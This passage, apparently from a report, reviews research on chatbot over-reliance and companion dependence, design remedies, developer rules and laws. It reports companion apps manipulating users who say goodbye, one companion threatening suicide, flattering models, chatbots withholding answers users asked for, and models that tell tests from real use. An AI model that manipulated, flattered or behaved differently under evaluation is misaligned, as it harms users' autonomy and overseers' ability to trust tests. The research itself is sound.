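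Users can also be hurt by a companion that is still available. Nguyen and colleagues describe a conversation in which a user told Replika that their spouse had been unfaithful, and it responded by asking for the user's name. The user angrily demanded that it pretend to be human for once. A person with other people to turn to might have closed the app at that point.

Harvard describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotionally manipulative replies when users signalled that they were about to leave. Some replies made users feel guilty for leaving, and others suggested that they weren't free to end the conversation. A user who stays longer because they felt pressured by such a reply may look attached in the company's data.

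### Vulnerable people and children

Small average effects can hide serious harm to a few people. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who had used companion chatbots before became more emotionally dependent than others over the month, and those who tended to avoid their emotions became lonelier. Fang and colleagues found these links in exploratory analyses and did not test what caused them. A trial of the general population also includes few people in severe crisis, and responsible researchers would not assign such people to a chatbot designed to make them attached.

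Most evidence about the most serious harm therefore comes from individual cases. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports on a paper that links extensive chatbot use to psychological harm and suicide. In a lawsuit against Character.AI's developer, the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III alleges that he became deeply attached to a Character.AI character and withdrew from his usual activities before he died by suicide. Such cases are strong reasons for caution, but they can't show how often chatbot use ends this way. They also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, because a person in despair may turn to one for the same reasons that put them at risk.

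There is even less experimental evidence on children, as the trials described here enrolled only adults. Survey estimates of how many young people use chatbots for companionship or support vary widely. Zhang and colleagues cite one survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, and Nguyen and colleagues cite others in which 12% used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Much of the gap could be because many teenagers who have tried a companion don't rely on one. Teenagers are still learning how to make friends and end quarrels, so spending hours with a companion that never needs anything from them may harm them more than it would harm an adult. This is a reasonable concern, but no long-term trial has tested it.

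### How comfort and displacement fit together

Chatbots can comfort people. Moen summarises experiments in which people felt less lonely after briefly using a companion chatbot, and the improvement was similar to that from a conversation with a human. Some users also say companion chatbots eased their suicidal thoughts, though such accounts can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

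The benefit of talking to a chatbot depends partly on whether people wanted one. In two experiments by Shi and colleagues, people said whether they would prefer to describe an emotional experience to an AI or to a stranger, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. People who wanted the AI and got it rated the conversation as more empathetic and enjoyable than people who talked to a stranger rated theirs. People who wanted a person but got the AI rated its empathy no higher than people rated the strangers'. A language model graded the AI's replies as about equally empathetic in both cases, so the difference probably came from how people received them. The experiments compared the AI with a stranger rather than a friend, and few people have to choose between a chatbot and a stranger when they are upset.

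Even so, talking to the AI made people more willing to talk to one again, including those who had wanted a person. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. The researchers did not check whom people turned to later, and some may have changed their minds.

A chatbot can relieve someone's loneliness in the short term and still make them lonelier in the long term. Suppose the supervisor's usual loneliness is 6 out of 10, and an evening with the chatbot lowers it by 2 points until morning. He stops ringing his brother because of those evenings, and each week without a call raises his usual level by 0.25 points. After eight weeks his usual level is 8, and a chat brings it down only to 6, where he began. An experiment that tested him before and after any one chat would correctly find a benefit,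 even though he has become lonelier over the eight weeks.

The effect of talking to a chatbot depends on whom the person would otherwise have talked to, and few studies measure that. Someone who talks to a chatbot at three in the morning and still rings his brother on Sundays gets comfort without losing touch with him. He might even use the chatbot to work out how to tell his brother what is wrong.

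This may also help explain why the experiments seem to disagree. Kirk and colleagues gave people 5 to 10 minutes of conversation a day, which is unlikely to replace a friend, and found no harm to their social health. Zhao and colleagues had people stop an established habit of at least 15 minutes a day, and their contact with other people increased. How long people have had the habit seems to matter more than how many minutes they spend on it each day, since loneliness fell further in people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, but not in those who used it more each day. Other differences between the studies could explain the results just as well. A direct test would have to randomly assign people to different amounts of use for a year or more and record whom they saw and phoned, but few people would agree to let researchers set their use for that long.

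## Which design changes reduce over-reliance and dependence?

Designers try to reduce over-reliance mostly by making it harder to accept an answer without thinking. To reduce emotional dependence, they can make a chatbot easier to leave. These changes take up users' time, inconvenience them or limit their freedom, and a change can achieve its immediate aim without making users better off.

### Making people think first

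Doctors and pilots use checklists and compulsory pauses to interrupt quick judgements. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, a 2026 paper on AI-assisted writing, traces cognitive forcing to such safety-critical work. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three-quarters of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

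When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and 48% of the time with cognitive forcing. Forcing also raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, though people with no AI found it 49% of the time. Across all questions, accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). These averages imply that when the AI was right, forcing lowered people's accuracy from roughly 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain.

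People rated the forcing designs as more complex but were not significantly less willing to use them. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy thinking hard. Their results support this for the complete task, which included choosing the best substitute. But when the AI was wrong, people who enjoy thinking hard and those who don't improved almost equally at finding the right ingredient.

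### Rejecting good advice along with bad

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested three changes to GPT-4o's advice with 400 participants: adding a reminder to verify the answer, highlighting uncertain words, and leaving out the final answer so that people had to work it out. In one task, people estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar, saw the advice and estimated again. The table shows how often they moved at all towards advice that differed from their first estimate.

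| | Full advice | Final answer left out |
|---|---|---|
| Followed good advice | 91% | 67% |
| Followed bad advice | 85% | 57% |

Leaving the final answer out of the advice clearly reduced over-reliance, but it also led people to reject more good advice. If good and bad advice were equally common, people would make the right choice only slightly more often. Given 100 pieces of each, people who see the full advice would choose correctly 106 times out of 200, by following 91 good pieces and rejecting 15 bad ones. Without the final answer, they would choose correctly 110 times, by following 67 good pieces and rejecting 43 bad ones.

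The trade-off is worse when the chatbot is more accurate. If its advice is good in 90 of 100 disagreements and people follow it at the same rates, the design change reduces the number of right choices from about 83 to 65. The change would then be worthwhile only if following bad advice did about eight times as much harm as ignoring good advice, which could be true for a drug dose but is unlikely for a recipe.

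The reminder to verify was the only change that significantly improved appropriate reliance, and only on logic questions from the American law school admission test. People who saw it followed 44% of wrong advice, compared with 56% without it, and slightly more of the right advice. This is encouraging for a measure that is so easy to add, but each person answered only two logic questions, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may not last. Everyone in the experiment also had to answer before seeing any advice, which is a form of cognitive forcing, so the changes might work differently for people who go straight to the chatbot.

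Ibrahim and colleagues suggest adding friction, such as an extra click, at critical decision points. Before drafting the warehouse supervisor's resignation letter, a chatbot could ask whether he has checked his benefits, but handle his other requests without added delay. Showing users arguments for and against an answer might also make them think, though the evidence for this is still weak.

### Questions and hints before answers

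A chatbot can also make people do part of the work by asking them questions. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), people who practised with a questioning tutor took 13.3 minutes, compared with 6.8 for those shown the correct answers. But they found the practice less burdensome and less frustrating than people who got explanations did. The difference in perceived burden was largest among people who knew least at the start, so designers shouldn't assume that beginners will dislike being questioned.

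Other evidence is less favourable. *An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes* (2026) found that high-school students processed the material more actively with a tutor than with an AI that solved the problem, but also showed more signs of stress. Observers inferred the stress from the students' behaviour, so some of it may have been concentration. In *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025), 21 teachers preferred a chatbot that gave direct advice on their teaching, and 13 preferred one that asked questions. One said of the questioning version, "I just want it to give me the solution". However, more of the teachers said they had learned something from the questions than from the advice.

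Hints work only if the chatbot withholds the solution when a student demands it. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a programming tutor with eight levels of help, ranging from encouragement to the full solution, with a leading question and a worked example of a different problem in between. Ordinary software sets the highest level allowed for each reply, based on a record of what the student has mastered, and allows weaker students more help. It never reads the student's messages, so the student can't talk it into raising the level. Other software removes any solution code that the model writes anyway.

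The tutor met all of Pisan's targets, which limited both how often it refused honest requests and how much it gave away. But the students were scripted characters, so the test doesn't show whether real students would learn from the tutor or keep using it.

### Do people leave study modes on?

In 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each added a study mode to their chatbots. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) describes how ChatGPT's Study Mode asks questions and gives hints, and how Gemini's Guided Learning explains ideas gradually and checks understanding. In informal tests that year, *TeachLM* (2025) found that ChatGPT's Study Mode still gave away answers with little prompting. OpenAI may have fixed this since, but users can still leave the mode.

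The most direct evidence on whether users switch off optional restrictions comes from a 2025 study by Amanpreet Kapoor and colleagues, which Pisan cites. They gave 885 students on a programming course a tutor that offered hints, with a button that revealed the solution. Half of the students pressed it for at least one of three problems, and 14% pressed it for all three. Many students therefore kept to the hints, but weaker students, who probably most needed the practice, were more likely to press the button. The study covered one lab session, so it can't show how many would still accept hints after a year.

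Students also use optional tutors mostly when they are short of time. Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026), in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, analysed 500 student conversations. A single exam week accounted for 59.7% of one optional tutor's use that semester. Students resisted its strict questioning about twice as much as they did a more flexible tutor that gave answers when pressed. But the same students had used the flexible tutor earlier in the semester, so tiredness and approaching exams may explain some of the difference.

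Giving only hints can also drive students to another product. In *Relying on LLMs* (2026), all six students who discussed quizzes opposed limits on answers, and two said they would switch models if refused. Six students are too few to show how common this is, but switching takes seconds. Withholding help also doesn't always improve learning, as the experiment with unrestricted tutoring found.

### Goodbyes that keep people talking

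Some companion apps make it harder for users to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited six apps by having GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Five of the apps responded with emotional manipulation in 37.4% of cases on average, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a well-being app called Flourish, never did. A companion app can therefore respond to a goodbye without manipulation, although one app doesn't prove that commercial incentives explain the difference.

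The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 adults, who talked to a companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and were free to leave.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed |
|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 seconds |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds |
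| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds |
| A claim that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds |

The analysis linked staying to curiosity and, when staying was measured by the number of messages people sent, also to anger. Enjoyment and guilt did not seem to be reasons people stayed. Many people replied out of politeness. In a sample of those who wrote again, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving.

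Spending an extra minute with an unfamiliar chatbot is far from emotional dependence, and these participants were paid and said goodbye as part of the task. The tactics might work differently on someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year. In another experiment, hinting at one more thing worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, so this tactic does not seem to need a long relationship.

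Companies can't rely on complaints to expose the most effective tactic, the hint about one more thing. When 1,137 other people each read one of these exchanges, those who saw the description of grabbing the user's arm rated the likelihood of abandoning the app at 74 out of 100, compared with 46 for those who saw a neutral farewell and 43 for those who saw the hint.

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had had romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, 13 of whom shared parts of their chats. Some companions begged for love or claimed to need care, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The sample is too small to show how often this happens, but it shows that the pressure to stay can go well beyond a delayed goodbye.

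The obvious remedy is for the chatbot to say a plain goodbye when a user leaves. Users lose almost nothing, though the company loses some of their time in the app and perhaps advertising revenue. Developers should also plan for permanent endings. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online companion communities, found that users who saw a change in their companion as reversible and blamed the company could get stuck trying to undo it. People who chose to end the relationship themselves and did so clearly found closure more easily. This suggests companies should state plainly when a companion is gone for good and give users time to say goodbye.

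### Breaks, limits and other people

A break reminder interrupts a conversation that has gone on longer than the user intended. OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025, and California requires them for minors on companion chatbots. Evidence from other products suggests these reminders have a small effect. In a 2014 study of online slot machines, Michael Auer and colleagues found that a message after 1,000 consecutive games made people about nine times as likely to stop, but nearly everyone kept playing.

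Limits that users can easily override may not do much more. TikTok gave teenagers a default one-hour limit that they could extend with a passcode. It reduced average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents that NPR reported on in 2024. A firm limit would reduce use of that product more, but it could also cut off a user in distress or send them to another app. Loneliness fell slightly in the two-week trial without AI assistants, which is some support for using chatbots less, but those participants had volunteered.

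Long sessions are also a poor sign of dependence. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a chatbot should respond more strongly when several worrying behaviours recur together, rather than react to every sign. In their companion conversations, 9.8% of users' messages contained a behaviour relevant to over-reliance, so a chatbot that reacted to each one would interrupt about one message in ten. But detecting a pattern means analysing intimate conversations over weeks, which seriously intrudes on users' privacy. The detection must also be accurate enough not to treat affectionate users as if they were unwell.

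If the supervisor has come back every night for a month, the chatbot could help by asking a specific question, such as "Does your brother know how bad work has become?", and then working out with him what to tell his brother. This is more likely to replace some of the chats than a general suggestion to see friends, which could hurt someone who has none. He would learn nothing new from another reminder that the chatbot is a machine. To test the prompt, designers could check whether users called someone and found it helpful. Shorter sessions alone wouldn't show that it worked, because sessions also get shorter when users close the app in annoyance.

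### Letting users adjust the chatbot

Personality settings can help people who know their own weaknesses. For example, someone who gets too attached to a warm companion can make it more formal. But users may also choose a personality that makes them dependent. More than half of the people in the earlier flattery experiment chose to continue with the flattering chatbot, and in the relationship-seeking trial, people found a moderately affectionate version most appealing. There is therefore little reason to expect personality settings to reduce dependence in general.

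Turning off memory probably protects privacy more than it reduces attachment, since memory made no detectable difference to how close people felt to the chatbot over five days. It could also make advice less one-sided, if old complaints would otherwise influence every reply. But users then have to explain their circumstances again, and may get worse advice if they leave something out.

People can also set how much help they want, but they may not use the setting. In *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025), students used an optional practice mode less than the general and homework modes. The platform could detect homework and switch to that mode automatically, but students had to select practice mode themselves. Students may also have wanted less practice. A developer who expects people to use a setting should probably ask about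 it at sign-up.

### The paternalism objection

A chatbot that withholds an answer for the user's good also overrides the user's choice. In 1972, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin described paternalism as, roughly, interfering in this way with a person's liberty for their own benefit. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that an adult's own good is never sufficient reason to compel them. On this view, a company has no right to decide that an adult should struggle with a problem when they asked for the solution.

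One reply is that refusing to help isn't compulsion. A friend who won't write your essay leaves you free to write it or ask someone else, and so does a chatbot when other chatbots are available. This weakens the charge but doesn't remove it. The friend may not want to write the essay, whereas the developer withholds the answer because it thinks it knows what is good for the user. The reply also depends on users being able to avoid the restriction easily, but the easier that is, the less the restriction protects them.

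Another reply, familiar from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's work on "nudges", is that every product needs some default, and giving an immediate answer influences behaviour as much as giving a hint does. This argument justifies choosing a default with users' interests in mind, but not making it hard to change.

### A student on the night before an exam

Suppose a chemistry student with two hours left to revise pastes a practice question into a chatbot and types, "Just the answer." The chatbot can't tell from that message whether she wants to check her own working or is about to copy a solution she won't remember in the morning.

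Withholding answers could easily harm a student who has one night to study for a chemistry exam. If the times in *Turning Errors into Successes* applied to each of her topics, she could cover 17 topics with a chatbot that gives answers, but only nine with one that asks questions. She might learn each of the nine better and still do worse in the exam. Copying answers for one night would also harm her chemistry skills much less than copying them for a term. The case for making her work out the answers herself is therefore weakest that night, which is also when she is most likely to object.

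Letting a student set the default herself answers most of the objection. If she turned on hints in September and can turn them off tonight with one click, nobody has overridden her choice. She will probably turn them off, as half of Kapoor's students did at least once, but that is acceptable if the hints have already made her practise for most of the term. If the company turned on the hints without asking her, the setting reflects only the company's guess about what she wants, though she can still reject it easily.

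She might instead have stated a goal in advance: "Don't give me answers, even if I beg." Frankfurt's account of autonomy gives some support for following that instruction, because in September she decided which of her later desires she wanted to act on. But she may not have been thinking of tonight, when covering the syllabus matters more than mastering one topic. The chatbot could remind her of the goal, ask whether it still applies and accept her reply. If she wants a stricter rule, in September she could choose a ten-minute delay. The delay would give her time to reconsider without locking her out, though she could still open another chatbot.

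Stricter protection is easier to justify if the user is 14. Mill exempted children from his harm principle, and the pupils in the Turkish maths trial who learned less with an ordinary chatbot did not notice that they had. A teacher can reasonably provide a tutor that gives only hints for schoolwork, just as a teacher can ban calculators from some lessons. Applying the same rule to everyone under 18 on every chatbot would be much harder to defend. It would require age checks, treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old taking the same exam, and refuse a pupil who had done the problem and only wanted to know whether she was right. It would be better for the chatbot to ask the 14-year-old for her attempt first, then tell her whether it is correct and show her the solution.

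## What do developers promise and laws require?

A developer's written rules partly determine whether its chatbot asks a 14-year-old for her own attempt before showing her the solution. Anthropic published its current rules for Claude, which it calls a constitution, in January 2026. OpenAI last revised its rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. Such rules are mostly voluntary. Bengio and colleagues report that only a few jurisdictions have begun to make developers' risk management methods legal requirements.

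### What the companies ask of their models

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith mostly explain values and leave the model to apply them. They worry that training on a narrow rule can have broad effects. If developers trained Claude to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this didn't serve the user, it might learn to put protecting itself from blame ahead of users' needs in other conversations too.

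OpenAI relies more than Anthropic on ranked instructions. Nobody can override a "root" rule in a conversation, users can explicitly override a "user-level" rule, and context can override a "guideline". The difference is one of degree, because OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also says models should use judgement where instructions don't cover a case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, nevertheless thinks the October revision widened the difference. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in hard cases.

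The table compares the two documents. OpenAI's column draws on Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), on OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and on passages that Mowshowitz quotes.

| Subject | Anthropic's rules for Claude | OpenAI's rules for its models |
|---|---|---|
| Users' choices | Voice concerns, but respect decisions that are the user's to make, even risky ones | Point out consequences the user may have missed, but don't decide for them |
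| Unhealthy reliance | Accept reliance that the user would endorse on reflection | Avoid language that could add to isolation or emotional reliance |
| Flattery | Give no empty validation and tell no white lies | Approach questions objectively, and don't take a side just because the user seems to want it |
| Claims of feeling | Treat its own nature as an open question | Be warm without implying an inner life |
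| Uncertainty | Express no more or less confidence than it has | Be truthful about what it knows and is unsure of, and clear about its limits |

Anthropic's test for reliance, whether the user would endorse it, resembles Frankfurt's account of autonomy. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can simply supply it unless the person has said they want to improve. But a model usually has to guess what a user would endorse, and OpenAI warns its models not to treat such a guess as a decision the user has already made.

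Both companies try to make their chatbots honest without being harsh. Amanda Askell, the constitution's main author, told Axios that saying something hard to hear can be a way of caring for a person (*How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*, 2026). In the constitution's example, a user whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done anything differently. Claude shouldn't necessarily answer that nothing could have helped, but it can point out that hindsight makes things look clearer than they were at the time.

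The companies differ most in how they handle a chatbot's claims to have feelings. The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants Claude to explore its own existence with curiosity, and to see itself as neither a science-fiction robot nor a digital human. In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues object to presenting an AI system as close to a person, and want Anthropic to tie its ethical terms to human rights law. OpenAI has been more wary of suggesting that a chatbot has an inner life. According to AiNews, OpenAI accepts "I'm doing well" as a reply to small talk, but warns that giving a chatbot a backstory could lead to unhealthy dependence and confusion. In a 2025 post, *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, OpenAI's Joanne Jang expected people to form real emotional connections with ChatGPT anyway.

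In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's rule that Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, even while playing another character.

Google's published guidelines for its Gemini app are much shorter and mostly list outputs to avoid. One rule is directly relevant to over-reliance: Gemini should not produce factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances.

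### When a user asks the chatbot to stop mentioning other people

Suppose the warehouse supervisor types, "I just want to vent. Stop telling me to ring my brother or see a counsellor." Anthropic lets users turn off suggestions of professional help if there are no signs of risk, so Claude could respond without repeating them. OpenAI's rules probably allow the same, because a model can avoid language that isolates people without recommending a relative in every reply.

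A month later, he adds, "You're all I need now, and I want you to agree." OpenAI added its rule on real-world ties in October 2025 as a root rule, so his request could not override it. Anthropic leaves more to Claude's judgement. Claude has to weigh his right to run his own life against his long-term well-being, and can give emotional support while showing that it wants him to have other people to turn to. Both models should therefore decline to agree that he needs nobody else, but Claude's replies may vary more with how he explains himself, because Claude has to weigh his request.

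### Written rules and actual behaviour

Both companies admit that their models don't always follow the rules. *SpecEval* (2025) cites as an example the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. The study tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 written rules, using developers' own models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. A developer can't easily dismiss a failure that its own model identified, though a model may miss faults that it shares with the one it is judging.

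Later product changes suggest that some of these problems persisted. In March 2026, OpenAI updated a ChatGPT model to use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…". In the experiment on companion apps' goodbyes, a similar tactic, hinting that the chatbot had one more thing to say, kept people talking longest. On the day OpenAI published its latest Model Spec, it updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to flatter users less, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The update applied to free users and those on the cheapest plan, but the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans did not change.

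### How developers test for emotional reliance

Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI defines emotional reliance as unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. OpenAI tests its models on difficult conversations in which the user shows signs of such attachment. Software checks whether each reply meets a written standard, such as encouraging contact with other people, and clinicians review some of the replies.

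OpenAI said its October 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. On the difficult emotional-reliance conversations, OpenAI reported that 97% of the updated model's replies met the standard, up from 50%. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 95.5%, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, but the faster Instant version fell from 94.5% to 93.8%. OpenAI has since released several newer models, so these scores are more useful as examples of how the measure works than as evidence of how ChatGPT behaves now.

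The main weakness is that OpenAI scores replies rather than what happens to users. A reply can recommend calling a friend and still be so comforting that the user comes back to the chatbot instead. The standard is also partly a matter of opinion. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

Anthropic has published results on two related problems, sycophancy and conversations about suicide and self-harm. In its figures from December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 responded appropriately to more than 98% of single messages that indicated a clear risk, but in longer conversations the rates were 86% and 78%. Long conversations therefore need their own tests. A user who is becoming dependent is much more likely to be in a long conversation, or a series of them, than to send one alarming message.

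### Public benchmarks

Two public benchmarks let outsiders compare companies. HumanAgencyBench, which Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues released in 2025, measures whether a chatbot supports people's control over their own lives. It has 500 test messages for each of six behaviours, such as correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user and keeping social boundaries. DarkBench, which Esben Kran and colleagues released the same year, tests for manipulative design. Its 660 prompts cover six behaviours, including flattery, attempts to keep the user talking and favouring the developer's own products.

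| | HumanAgencyBench | DarkBench |
|---|---|---|
| What it scores | How far a reply supports the user's agency | Whether a reply contains a manipulative pattern |
| Judge | A language model with a marking scheme | Three language models |
| Published results | Low to moderate support across 20 models | Manipulative patterns in 48% of conversations across 14 models |
| Main weakness | Some of the behaviour it rewards is a matter of taste | The average combines very different behaviours |

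Both benchmarks show that an overall score can hide large differences between behaviours. Anthropic's models supported users' agency most overall on HumanAgencyBench, but did worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values. On DarkBench, the tested models showed unwanted behaviour in 48% of conversations on average, but they flattered users in 13% of the relevant conversations and subtly changed the meaning of a text they were asked to rewrite in 79%.

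People can also reasonably disagree about what counts as good behaviour. The supervisor may want a straight recommendation to resign, and a chatbot that insists on leaving the decision to him could score well without helping him. Both benchmarks test single replies to artificial messages, so they can't detect a habit that forms over months. The published results cover models from 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor basis for ranking today's products.

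Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes it harder to trust tests run before release. Researchers could check benchmark scores against records of real conversations, as Sharma and colleagues did for disempowerment, but only the companies have those records.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act covers AI systems of every kind. The other laws in the table target chatbots that offer something like a relationship.

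| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | In force since | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Anyone selling or using an AI system in the EU | No manipulative techniques, or exploitation of vulnerable people, that cause or are likely to cause significant harm | 2 February 2025 | National authorities; fines up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of systems that interact directly with people | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 | National authorities; fines up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
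| California, SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | AI notice if users could be misled; a published procedure for suicide risk; extra protection for known minors | 1 January 2026 | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| New York's AI companion law | Operators of AI companions | Notice that the companion isn't human; a procedure for suicide and self-harm risk | 5 November 2025 | State attorney general; penalties up to $15,000 a day |
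| China's interim measures on human-like interactive services | Providers of services that simulate a person and interact emotionally | AI notice; reminders after two hours of continuous use; help in a crisis; protection of minors | 15 July 2026 | Regulators can order changes or suspend a service |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act, chiefly the rules for high-risk systems. It also proposed giving providers of existing systems more time to mark AI-generated content. The proposal did not change the date from which people must be told that they are talking to an AI.

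The EU's ban on manipulation covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and distort a person's behaviour by seriously impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must also decide something they otherwise wouldn't have, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A companion chatbot that threatened suicide to stop a user from leaving might meet these conditions. Ordinary flattery would be much harder to bring under the ban, especially if it came from preference training and nobody at the company intended it. A separate ban covers exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation.

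California law defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The law exempts customer-service bots, some video-game characters and some voice assistants. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. It must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

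New York instead defines an AI companion by what it does. It remembers earlier conversations to personalise later ones, asks unprompted emotional questions, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. Its operator must give every user, not only minors, a notice at the start of a conversation (no more than once a day) and at least every three hours after that.

These definitions matter because most people who seek emotional support from AI use general-purpose chatbots. ChatGPT can remember a user and discuss a break-up, so it may well count as a companion chatbot in California. In New York, a company could more easily argue that it didn't design its general assistant to simulate a relationship.

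### Do the duties match the harms?

Telling people that they are talking to an AI does little if they already know, so the EU's exemption for obvious cases is sensible. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the notice that reduced persuasion disclosed the chatbot's aim and instructions. None of these laws generally requires that disclosure from an ordinary chatbot.

Reminders after two or three hours of continuous use would miss most users, including many dependent ones, because long sessions are a poor sign of dependence. Someone who opens an app for ten minutes twenty times a day could be using it compulsively and never see one. Such reminders could still interrupt an all-night conversation, when a user may be tired or in distress.

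No trial has measured whether crisis procedures prevent suicides, so the case for them rests on how serious the harm is. A rule can be justified without that evidence when people could die during a delay and a referral imposes little burden. California's reports will show how many referrals a company makes, but they won't show how many users called the crisis line or whether calling helped.

Protection of minors has a similar gap. California's extra duties apply when the operator knows the user is a minor, so they may not protect a 14-year-old who gives a false age. Stricter age checks would identify more children but would require adults to hand over identity documents or let the company estimate their age from what they write.

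None of the duties in the table, such as an accurate AI notice, a break reminder or a crisis procedure, would have corrected the supervisor's false belief about unemployment benefit. General law sometimes covers false statements by chatbots. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt after its website's chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. The airline had argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him.

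Moffatt had an unusually strong case because the chatbot belonged to the company that sold him the ticket and described that company's own policy. A general-purpose chatbot that answers a question about German unemployment benefit is describing another organisation's rules, and its developer normally warns in the terms of use that answers may be wrong. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, but not purely financial loss, so the supervisor couldn't use it to recover twelve weeks' benefit.

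Lawmakers can't simply ban wrong answers, because every chatbot gives some. They could require developers to publish error rates for subjects such as benefits and medicines, or to have outsiders check whether linked pages support the claims beside them. Either requirement would address the poorly supported health statements in Agnoli and colleagues' audit more directly than another notice that AI can make mistakes. But published error rates might affect developers more than users, who seldom know what to do with them.

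### Would broader rules restrict useful support?

A company that faces penalties for every conversation about loneliness may decide it is safest for its chatbot to refuse to discuss it, which could harm someone who has nobody else to talk to. Askell and Carlsmith think unhelpfulness has real downsides and is not a safe default, and they list excessive warnings and condescension among the faults they want Claude to avoid. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed AB 1064, which would have restricted companion chatbots for children more tightly than SB 243. He feared the bill could amount to a ban on minors using such products.

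The objection is strongest against rules that define harm as emotional closeness, since many people find closeness comforting and don't become dependent. It is weaker against the laws now in force in California and New York, which allow emotional conversations and mostly require notices and emergency procedures. More broadly, Bengio and colleagues write that governments can entrench measures that don't work if they act early, but can leave people exposed to harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

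Rules about specific conduct would restrict users less. The Chinese regulator's December 2025 draft required companion services to offer an easy way out and to stop promptly when a user asked to leave. Such a rule would forbid a companion from responding to a goodbye by hinting that it has something more to say. It wouldn't limit how long people could talk to the companion, and an inspector could check compliance by saying goodbye and seeing how the companion responds.
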